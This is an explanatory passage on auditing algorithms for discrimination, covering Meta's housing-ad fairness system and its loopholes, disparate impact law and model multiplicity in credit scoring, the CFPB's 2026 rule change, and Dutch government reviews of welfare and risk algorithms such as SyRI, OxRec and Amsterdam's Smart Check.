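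### What the target did not count

A company that has to meet a numerical target will design its system around that target. Facebook's target was a percentage of impressions, and Imana and colleagues identify several ways to improve that percentage without giving more people a chance of a home.

The variance is calculated from impressions, not from the number of people who see an advertisement. If an advertiser's eligible audience is half men and half women, Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero.

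Meta could also close a gap by leveling down, which means giving the better-served group less. Suppose 60 men and 40 women see an advertisement once each, and the eligible audience is again evenly split. Meta could remove the gap by showing the advertisement to 20 more women or to 20 fewer men, and the settlement treated both solutions as equally good.

The experiments showed signs of levelling down. On average, advertisements with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advertisement, it reached fewer people in both groups. Higher bids for people who are less likely to click use up the advertiser's budget sooner. The exact percentages are uncertain because the budgets were small and the two copies may have faced different competition. The housing label might also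 affect delivery in ways unrelated to the system.

Another loophole is that every advertisement above the minimum size counts equally. The researchers had no spending data for housing advertisements, so they looked at nearly 33,000 political ones. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements were distributed similarly, Meta could make no changes to the largest campaigns and still meet a target of 81%. There is no evidence that it did so. In Guidehouse's reports of June and October 2024, advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than the full set, though a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small.

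The researchers recommend counting people instead of impressions, setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, and guarding against levelling down. They also tested a simpler way to balance an audience by dividing the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. They compared the results with those of a single campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person.

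This resembles the less discriminatory alternative that New York's financial regulator asks insurers to look for, since it serves both the advertiser and the public better. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and dividing a budget among many combinations of groups would be difficult. Housing advertisers could not do it themselves on Facebook, because the settlement ruled out targeting by race. Meta would have to divide the money for them, using the race estimates it already makes.

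Meta publicly defended the system before these experiments. In a July 2023 addition to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company cited the reviewer's verification as a step towards fairer advertising. The reviewer received no information on costs, and its figures counted impressions, so its verification does not address the researchers' criticisms.

### After June 2026

Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, the date the U.S. Department of Justice announced when it agreed the targets with Meta. Neither side appears to have said publicly what happened next, or whether the system is still running. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse. The latest covers the period to August 2024, so the public record of compliance ends nearly two years before the settlement's end date.

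Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, part of its advertising rules, requires American housing advertisers to label their advertisements and use approved targeting options. The label used to switch the system on, but the requirement does not prove that it still does. Discriminatory delivery remains unlawful under the Fair Housing Act after the end of the settlement. However, the government would now have to prove a violation, whereas under the settlement it could compare Meta's figures with the targets.

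Authorities elsewhere have acted without a numerical target. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in October 2026 that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found sex discrimination in how Meta shows job advertisements. In the Anadolu Ajansı interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, she described an earlier test in which the campaign group Global Witness paid to run real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. The group found that Meta showed them selectively by sex.

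An American agency could use the same approach to test whether the housing label still makes a difference. The 72 advertisements in Imana and colleagues' first experiment had a combined budget of $1,440. An agency could repeat the experiment without Meta's cooperation, as long as the company still lets advertisers upload lists of people and tells them where the viewers live.

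## How much of a credit model a regulator needs to see

The Justice Department could judge how Facebook delivered housing advertisements by comparing two audiences, without examining the delivery model. A credit model is harder to judge by its results, because American law has allowed lenders to turn down people who are unlikely to repay, even where this excludes more of one group than another. A regulator who finds a gap between groups therefore also has to ask whether a different model, which the lender may never have built, could have predicted repayment about as well with a smaller gap.

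### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A bank that charges women more because they are women commits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection with the jobs.

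From 1977, the regulation implementing ECOA applied the same "effects test" to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, abolished it in 2026 through a rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The test survives for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. It has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a particular practice puts a protected group at a marked disadvantage. For a credit model, this usually means comparing approval rates or interest rates. Lenders mostly may not ask about race except for mortgages, so testers estimate it from names and addresses, as Meta did.
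2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need, for example because the model predicts who will default.
3. The challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, using a model that predicts defaults well. The lender passes the second step. But if another model would approve 60% and 52% with the same losses, the lender has no good reason to keep the first.

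In court, the challenger has to find a less discriminatory alternative to the lender's model, even though the lender has the data. Examiners can get around this problem. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its staff had used open-source software to build alternatives to some lenders' credit-scoring models, and that some of these had smaller gaps between groups and comparable accuracy.

### Many models, almost equally accurate

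Such alternatives are common because very different formulas can predict repayment about equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) tried several standard methods on the same American credit-bureau records to predict who would repay a new credit card.

| Method | Mean squared error | Chance of ranking a repayer above a defaulter |
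|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.0934 | 86.7% |
| Random forest | 0.0946 | 86.1% |
| Linear regression | 0.0959 | 86.0% |
| Neural network | 0.0973 | 85.0% |
| One commercial credit score alone | 0.1031 | 84.3% |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), so lower is better.

Credit records contain hundreds of overlapping facts, so a model can detect that someone is short of money from missed payments, balances close to the limit or a burst of applications for new cards. Which of these signals it uses may hardly change the number of mistakes, but it changes who suffers them. For example, two models might each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, but one might wrongly reject 40 Black applicants who would have repaid and the other 15.

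There is also a mathematical reason why the first part of a gap is cheap to remove. Start with the most accurate possible model. Let g be the probability, judging by the credit record, that an applicant belongs to the majority group, and let p be the average of g. Now subtract c × (g − p) from each applicant's predicted chance of repayment, where c sets the size of the adjustment. If V is the variance of g, it follows from Blattner and colleagues' set-up that

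extra squared error = c² × V,

reduction in the gap = c × V ÷ (p × (1 − p)).

Doubling the adjustment doubles the reduction in the gap between groups but quadruples the added error. In the bureau records, the most accurate model gave majority applicants an average predicted chance of repayment 10.1 percentage points higher than it gave minority applicants. Removing nearly all of this gap raised the error from 0.0934 to 0.1077. By the formula, removing half as much would raise it to about 0.097, roughly the same as the neural network's error.

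A lender that searches honestly for alternatives records, before it sees any results, how it will measure accuracy and the gap, how much accuracy it would give up, and which inputs and methods it will try. It keeps every model it builds, including those it rejects.

A selective search for alternatives can look as thorough as a complete one. The lender might remove inputs one at a time, find that each removal slightly reduces accuracy, and report that no alternative exists, without having tried a different method. It might also insist that an alternative match the original model's accuracy to the fourth decimal place.

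A lender can appear fairer than it is by testing many models and choosing the one with the luckiest result. Suppose it builds 100 models that all have a true gap of four points, and chance typically moves each measurement by one point, independently of the others. The best-looking model will appear to have a gap of about 1.5 points. Retesting that model on applicants whose data wasn't used to choose it would expose this.

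### Judging a model by a summary

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by allowing only models that are simple enough to read. Blattner and colleagues argue that this usually costs too much. In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator wants accuracy too, but subtracts a penalty for the difference in average scores:

regulator's aim = accuracy − λ × (average majority score − average minority score),

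where λ is the weight the regulator gives to the gap. The lender's model is too complicated for the regulator to read in full, or the lender keeps it secret. The regulator sees only a summary, a linear regression that describes how the model's predictions vary with a handful of inputs. It dictates the numbers in the summary, and the lender may then use any model that matches them.

The lender will comply on whatever the summary of its model covers and do what it prefers on the rest. Suppose a credit score depends on missed payments and on the applicant's college. If the summary covers only missed payments, the regulator can control how much those count, but the lender can still lower the scores of applicants from certain colleges, including colleges where many students are Black.

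So each policy has a cost. With a simple model, the regulator controls everything but loses whatever the other inputs could have predicted. With a complex model and a summary, it keeps most of the accuracy but can't correct the part of the disagreement that the summary leaves out. Let L be the lender's ideal model, R the regulator's, and S any linear formula in the few permitted inputs. The regulator does better with complex models if and only if

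min E[(L − R − S)²] < min E[(R − S)²],

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the best available S. In words, a few inputs must describe the disagreement between the two ideal models better than they describe the regulator's own ideal. This is often the case, because good predictions may need hundreds of inputs while the two sides disagree about only a few. Simple models win when the disagreement is large and runs through the whole formula.

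A simple model can even create a conflict between the regulator and the lender. Suppose they differ only in which borrowers they care about most, with the regulator more concerned about those in poorer areas. A flexible model suits both because it can give every type of borrower the best available prediction. With a simple model, better predictions for one type can mean worse predictions for another, and the lender will favour the types it serves most.

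The inequality also shows which summary the regulator should request. General explanation tools pick the inputs that account for most of the variation in scores, but the lender and the regulator may agree about those. A targeted summary picks the inputs that best capture their disagreement. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the inputs that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they matter less for repayment.

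### The test on credit-bureau records

Blattner and colleagues tried this on the files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. The complex model had 518 inputs, none of them race, and each summary had five. In the test, the lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Mean squared error |
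|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five inputs | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | nearly zero | 0.1031 |

The general summary focused on past repayment problems, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary included the average credit limit on a person's cards. The unconstrained model predicted fewer defaults for people with high limits, and the regulator's numbers removed that advantage. A high limit partly reflects how easily someone got credit in the past, so using it can carry past exclusion from credit into a new decision.

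In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession instead of a gap between groups. Both summaries again beat the simple model, but the targeted one was only slightly better than the general one. Much the same inputs predict defaults in a recession as in normal times.

The targeted summary nearly closes the gap, but it raises the lender's squared error to 0.1031, the same as for a single commercial credit score. By that measure, the lender loses everything it gained from using 518 inputs. The financial loss may be smaller, because squared error penalises changes in the predictions even when they barely change the ranking.

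The simple model was also a weak baseline. With five inputs, it predicted worse than the commercial score. The pattern held with ten and twenty inputs, but an ordinary linear regression on the full set had an error of only 0.0959. A regulator willing to read several hundred coefficients could have full disclosure and most of the accuracy. The test is therefore stronger evidence against using few inputs than against using readable formulas.

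The theory also rests on favourable assumptions. Both sides measure accuracy by squared error, and the lender may use any formula that satisfies the summary. The regulator knows the relevant patterns in the data as well as the lender does, and knows in advance which harm to look for. The lender wants only accuracy, so it doesn't use the hidden part of the model to discriminate on purpose. A real regulator would have to check for deliberate discrimination, and would need an estimate of each person's race in a sample of applicants to choose the right inputs.

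The penalty applies to the raw difference in scores, but a lender can justify some of that difference at the second legal step. A summary could also miss a badly chosen target like Impact Pro's.

### People who never got a loan

Everyone in the fairness test had received a credit card, because a lender can find out whether people repay only by lending to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of them default. The lender made 70 mistakes if all 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted and 370 if they all would have repaid, so its error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The range is widest for the group with the highest rejection rate, which is often the group the regulator is worried about.

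Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what a regulator can infer with incomplete information. They compare decision rules on the error rate in each of two groups and the size of the gap between those rates. A lender's rule is off the frontier if another rule would improve one of these measures without worsening the others.

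Their first result needs no assumption about why the lender approved some people and not others. It applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal approval rates. The regulator checks whether any possible set of outcomes for the rejected applicants would put the lender's rule on the frontier. If none would, the researchers can construct a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and keeps approval rates at least as equal, whatever the rejected applicants' outcomes would have been.

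Suppose a lender approves a certain type of applicant, 60% of whom default, and this type makes up 5% of each of the two groups being compared. Rejecting them all would prevent more mistakes than it caused. The approval rate would fall by five points in both groups, so the gap between them would stay the same. We can work this out without knowing how the previously rejected applicants would have behaved, because the decisions about them don't change.

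That alternative improves accuracy without giving anyone a loan. To judge whether a lender should approve more people, a regulator usually needs to estimate how often rejected applicants would have repaid. Liu and colleagues' second result assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics would have repaid equally often. If the lender approved a quarter of the applicants with a certain record, each of those borrowers counts four times, to represent themselves and three rejected applicants. With enough data, a regulator can use this weighting to estimate the whole frontier and test statistically for a less discriminatory alternative.

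The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something that isn't in the records. The method also needs some approved applicants of every type, and a lender that rejects everyone below a fixed score has none below that score. The lender could fill the gap by lending to a small random sample of those people, though this would lead to some extra defaults. Liu and colleagues are still developing software and applications to real data.

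### What incomplete data does to an audit

Regulators and outside auditors may also lack data because a company withholds or alters it, sometimes to protect privacy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits in *Access Denied* (2025) to test how much this affects the results. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health coverage among 221,702 people in New York State. They measured the racial gap using good data, then degraded the data and measured the gap again.

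| What the auditor received | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise for privacy | Little, unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy |
| A small sample | A true gap of seven points appeared to favour the wrong group in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 |
| Records without an important input | Large gaps looked smaller |
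| Records with values missing only for the disadvantaged group | Small gaps looked larger, and large gaps smaller |
| Artificial records that imitate real ones | Gaps shrank or disappeared |

Artificial data misled audits the most. One widely used generator produced records in which groups appeared to be treated equally, whether the real gap between them was small or large. A company could give an auditor such a dataset in good faith, and the auditor would clear a biased model.

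Neither model concerned credit, and the researchers created the large gaps by reassigning people's race. The errors may therefore be larger or smaller for a lender, but small samples and missing inputs would cause the same kinds of problems.

A missing input causes problems if the auditor has to run the model on records that lack it, but not if the company supplies predictions made from the complete records. An auditor with no access to the model can try to rebuild it, but for the parole data, reaching similar reliability this way took about 160% more records, and the auditor needed to know the type of model and its settings.

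These results are consistent with Blattner and colleagues' case for summaries. In their theory, a summary works because the regulator chooses it for a purpose and it describes the complete model, whereas the simulated auditors had to use whatever data remained after someone else removed some. Accurate totals for each group can be enough for the first step of a disparate impact claim. The third step normally requires individual records, because nobody can train and test an alternative model on a few totals.

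### Two lenders under examination

Upstart, an American company, makes software that banks use to approve and price personal loans. Its model considered education as well as credit history. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Upstart a no-action letter, which meant that the agency's staff did not intend to take action against the company over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to share test results with the agency. In 2019 the agency reported that, in these tests, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and produced no disparities that called for further analysis.

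In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's offers on a five-year loan of $30,000 for hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. This black-box test showed that an applicant's college affected the offer, but not how Black applicants as a whole fared.

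Later that year Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found lower approval rates for Black applicants and looked for less discriminatory models. According to the final report, Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose and still count as viable.

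Upstart's concern was reasonable, because small losses of accuracy cost money. On 100,000 loans of $10,000 each, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the default rate means 100 more defaults and up to $1 million in losses. But if the difference in accuracy between two models is smaller than the uncertainty in measuring it, the lender can't show that the fairer one is less accurate. A regulator could decide how much accuracy a lender may lose before the search for a fairer model starts, perhaps based on the drops the lender has accepted for other reasons. Relman Colfax had more access than most outsiders get, but it could only make recommendations.

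Massachusetts had legal powers when it investigated Earnest, a student-loan company. In July 2025 the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A separate rule automatically rejected certain applicants because of their immigration status. She also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on its staff's earlier discretionary decisions.

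An investigator could have detected the effect of the college default rate with a well-targeted summary. A model trained on loan officers' decisions can learn their prejudices, but an investigator would need documents and interviews to show that this caused a gap.

The settlement required Earnest to set up regular fair-lending tests, written policies and internal controls for its models, and to report to the attorney general. These procedural duties don't settle how much accuracy a lender should give up for a less discriminatory model, which is the question that divided Relman Colfax and Upstart. A company can test alternative models every year and reject them all as too inaccurate.

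### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from its ECOA regulation that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged in April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

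The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA's wording doesn't allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. ECOA only prohibits discriminating "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination.

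Opponents reply that Congress wrote ECOA soon after *Griggs*, in which the Court had used the same phrase to describe disparate impact. They also point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. Under ECOA, punitive damages depend partly on the extent to which a violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB answers that the provision may distinguish between degrees of intent, and that a committee report can't add to the text of a law.

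Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA and two more have assumed they are valid, but the CFPB objects that none of them analysed the statute's wording closely. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. The textual argument is serious, though courts that accepted it would have to abandon a reading that regulators had followed for almost fifty years.

The two sides also disagree about how the test affects lenders. Supporters of the rule say that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when designing policies, and deters them from trying new ones that might widen access to credit. They add that lenders already have a strong incentive to lend to people who will repay, and that deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race remains illegal. Opponents argue that intent is hard to prove, especially for automated models, and that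 the CFPB gave no examples of lenders favouring some applicants to avoid liability.

The search for less discriminatory alternatives is at the centre of this dispute. A lender has to use information about race to compare the models, even if the model it chooses never receives that information. Critics see this as a step towards balancing outcomes by race. Defenders can reply that every applicant still faces the same formula, and that ignoring the racial gap in outcomes when choosing between two equally accurate models is also a decision. Their reply becomes weaker as the lender gives up more accuracy to close the gap, because the lender is then deliberately moving predictions away from the best estimate of who will repay.

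An intent-based law also works poorly for fitted models, because training can produce a gap that nobody at the lender wanted. An investigator who has to prove intent will look for emails and design records, and may find nothing wrong with a model even when a fairer, equally accurate one could replace it.

The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

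The rule matters most for loans that have nothing to do with housing, such as credit cards, Upstart's personal loans and Earnest's student loans. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover these, so borrowers depend on state law or on persuading a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA. Some lenders told the CFPB they would keep testing because of other laws, and asked it to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race for that purpose. Lenders also have reason to be careful because applicants can sue under ECOA up to five years after a violation. If the courts reject the new rule, a lender may have to defend models it chose while federal agencies had stopped checking.

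## How Dutch authorities examined their own welfare and fraud algorithms

Dutch authorities that examine welfare and fraud algorithms start with an advantage over a regulator examining a bank's model, which has to get the data from the bank. The state owns the welfare and fraud systems, keeps the records of the people they score and can switch them off. Most of these examinations came after two national systems had failed publicly.

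### The benefits scandal and SyRI

From April 2013, the Dutch benefits office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. Nationality was one of the model's inputs. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains that the number of checks depended on how many staff were free. When few staff were free, they checked only the applications with the highest risk of errors.

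Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The benefits office had stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law, and the data protection authority found that using nationality was discriminatory.

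The tax authorities used the model to choose whom to check, but not to set the penalties. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) also blames the harsh enforcement rules they applied to childcare benefits. A subgroup analysis could have shown the effect of nationality, but not how much harm a wrong accusation would cause.

The other system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), let public bodies combine their data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to pick out people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to look for fraud. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters could otherwise adapt to them, so the judges could not check how SyRI worked or whether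 it discriminated against people in the poor neighbourhoods where the authorities used it. The authorities did not automatically tell people that they had a risk report on file, so those people could hardly challenge it. The court did not know SyRI's error rates, but it decided that the law had too few safeguards to justify such an intrusion.

### Nine algorithms and one framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which independently checks how the government spends money and carries out policy, discussed the SyRI ruling in *Understanding algorithms*, its 2021 study of government algorithms. The government did not yet have a framework of basic requirements for algorithms, and the Court of Audit developed one for the study. In 2022 it applied the framework to nine algorithms then in use. It deliberately picked algorithms that affected many people and seemed likely to have problems, so the results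 are not representative of the government as a whole.

The framework has questions on governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles are part of all four. Auditors ask, for example, whether the agency has defined the algorithm's purpose, whether the performance measures match that purpose, and who can change the code. The agencies had to explain how they limited each risk and supply documents to prove it. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard and judged how much risk remained. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the main points.

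| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange | Sends councils signals for checking welfare payments | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for Covid business support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
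| Benefits office | Helps assess applications for rent benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points |
| Identity data agency | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points |

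The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An unauthorised change could do a lot of harm. The benefits office's automated rules calculate €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer).

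The auditors could inspect most of the models and explain roughly how they worked, but not the passport photograph system. The identity data agency had hired a supplier to develop and run that system without clear agreements about the algorithm, and did not know which inputs it used. The agency therefore couldn't examine the algorithm to see whether it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often. Comparing rejection rates by nationality would have answered that question without access to the model.

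Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and the Court of Audit did not calculate error rates for different groups itself, so it could not rule out bias. A pass therefore means that an organisation had its risks under control on paper and in its procedures, but it does not show that the organisation's decisions were fair or correct. The enterprise agency had never analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody knew whether it was rejecting the right applications.

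The report warns that fraud records, like arrest records, partly reflect where officials looked. If officials once focused more on fraudsters who hid a live-in partner than on others, and most of those fraudsters are women, a model trained on those cases will lead officials to check more women and record more violations among them.

The government asked its own experts whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the agencies fixed the problems. The experts said they could, and the government accepted that. Several agencies disputed the findings, and the Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying. The Court has no power to order an agency to stop using an algorithm.

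The Court of Audit has continued to examine three algorithms a year in its annual audits, according to a letter from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). For 2025 it chose systems at Customs and the police (Algemene Rekenkamer). Its *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems that they were using or had tested, most of which the Court will never audit at its current rate. *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that around half had no proper risk assessment and that only 5% were in the public algorithm register.

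The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, enforces privacy law and has a department that coordinates the oversight of algorithms. The department regularly publishes surveys of the risks, such as the *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024). The authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that government agencies were still widely using ill-considered algorithms that discriminate, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

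### Reading the code

The Justice and Security Inspectorate, which supervises the police, prisons and probation, found much more basic errors by reading source code. In 2025 it examined OxRec, a formula that estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Probation officers used OxRec in about 44,000 cases a year, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), and judges read the resulting advice.

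Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) reports that the software had been wrong since its introduction in 2018. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people not in prison, and it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Inspectorate ran the possible combinations of answers through the formula with and without these and other faults.

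| Risk category given | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The table compares the software with its developers' intended formula, so it can't show how often either one was wrong about who reoffended. The intended formula had weaknesses too. Its developers had fitted it to data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and it ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 75% of the time in Sweden but only 68% of the time in a Dutch test. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

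The probation service had chosen not to use migration background. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners, instead of retraining the formula without this input. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people who had such an illness scored too low. The formula still used income and neighbourhood. In 2020 Professor Gijs van Dijck had warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, but the service decided that there was no discrimination and did not try to measure it.

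The Inspectorate's staff found the errors using code that the probation service had been able to read for seven years. The service has since stopped using OxRec and hopes to bring it back after fixing the faults. The Inspectorate did not investigate how the scores affected advice or sentences.

### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to find this kind of problem before a system went into use. In the city's welfare office, a caseworker reads every application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworkers' screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected that it would save €2.4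 million a year.

Much of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from a joint investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them the model and its code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data. The reporters had to trust the totals they got back. These largely agreed with the city's internal reports, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

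According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that this label left room for subjective judgement. The data also had the selective labels problem found in credit data, because investigators had looked only at people whom somebody already suspected.

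The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a person's score.

Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. That threshold sounds cautious, but more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of new applications really deserve investigation, and nothing else differs. The true odds for someone with a score of 0.56 are then

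(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

or a chance of about 9%. Ten out of eleven people with that score would have nothing to hide.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version of the model on four measures that a city could reasonably use.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
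| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, while the last suggests the opposite. Amsterdam chose wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags, whereas the third measure requires it to know which unflagged applicants had a correct application.

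But an improvement on one measure can make another worse. For any group,

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

If the model kept flagging 53.0% of non-Dutch and 34.6% of Dutch applicants, the two groups would have equal shares of wrongly flagged people only if 25.8% of non-Dutch flags were wrong. Compared with flagged non-Dutch applicants, flagged Dutch applicants would then be even more likely than before to have done nothing wrong.

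The last three of the four measures also depend on the investigators' labels. By these figures, investigators considered 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Prejudice could explain some of that difference. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, and 354 of those flags counted as correct. If investigators had been wrong about 50 of those 354, the true share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would be 22.7% instead of 17.7%, and nobody could detect the error from the city's data.

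### The correction and the live pilot

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

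Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some cases count more than others. In an invented example, investigators labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants "investigation worthy". The city could count each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as 1.17 cases, and adjust the remaining cases the other way. Both groups would then have a weighted rate of 52.5%, so the model could no longer learn that traits common among non-Western applicants predict the label.

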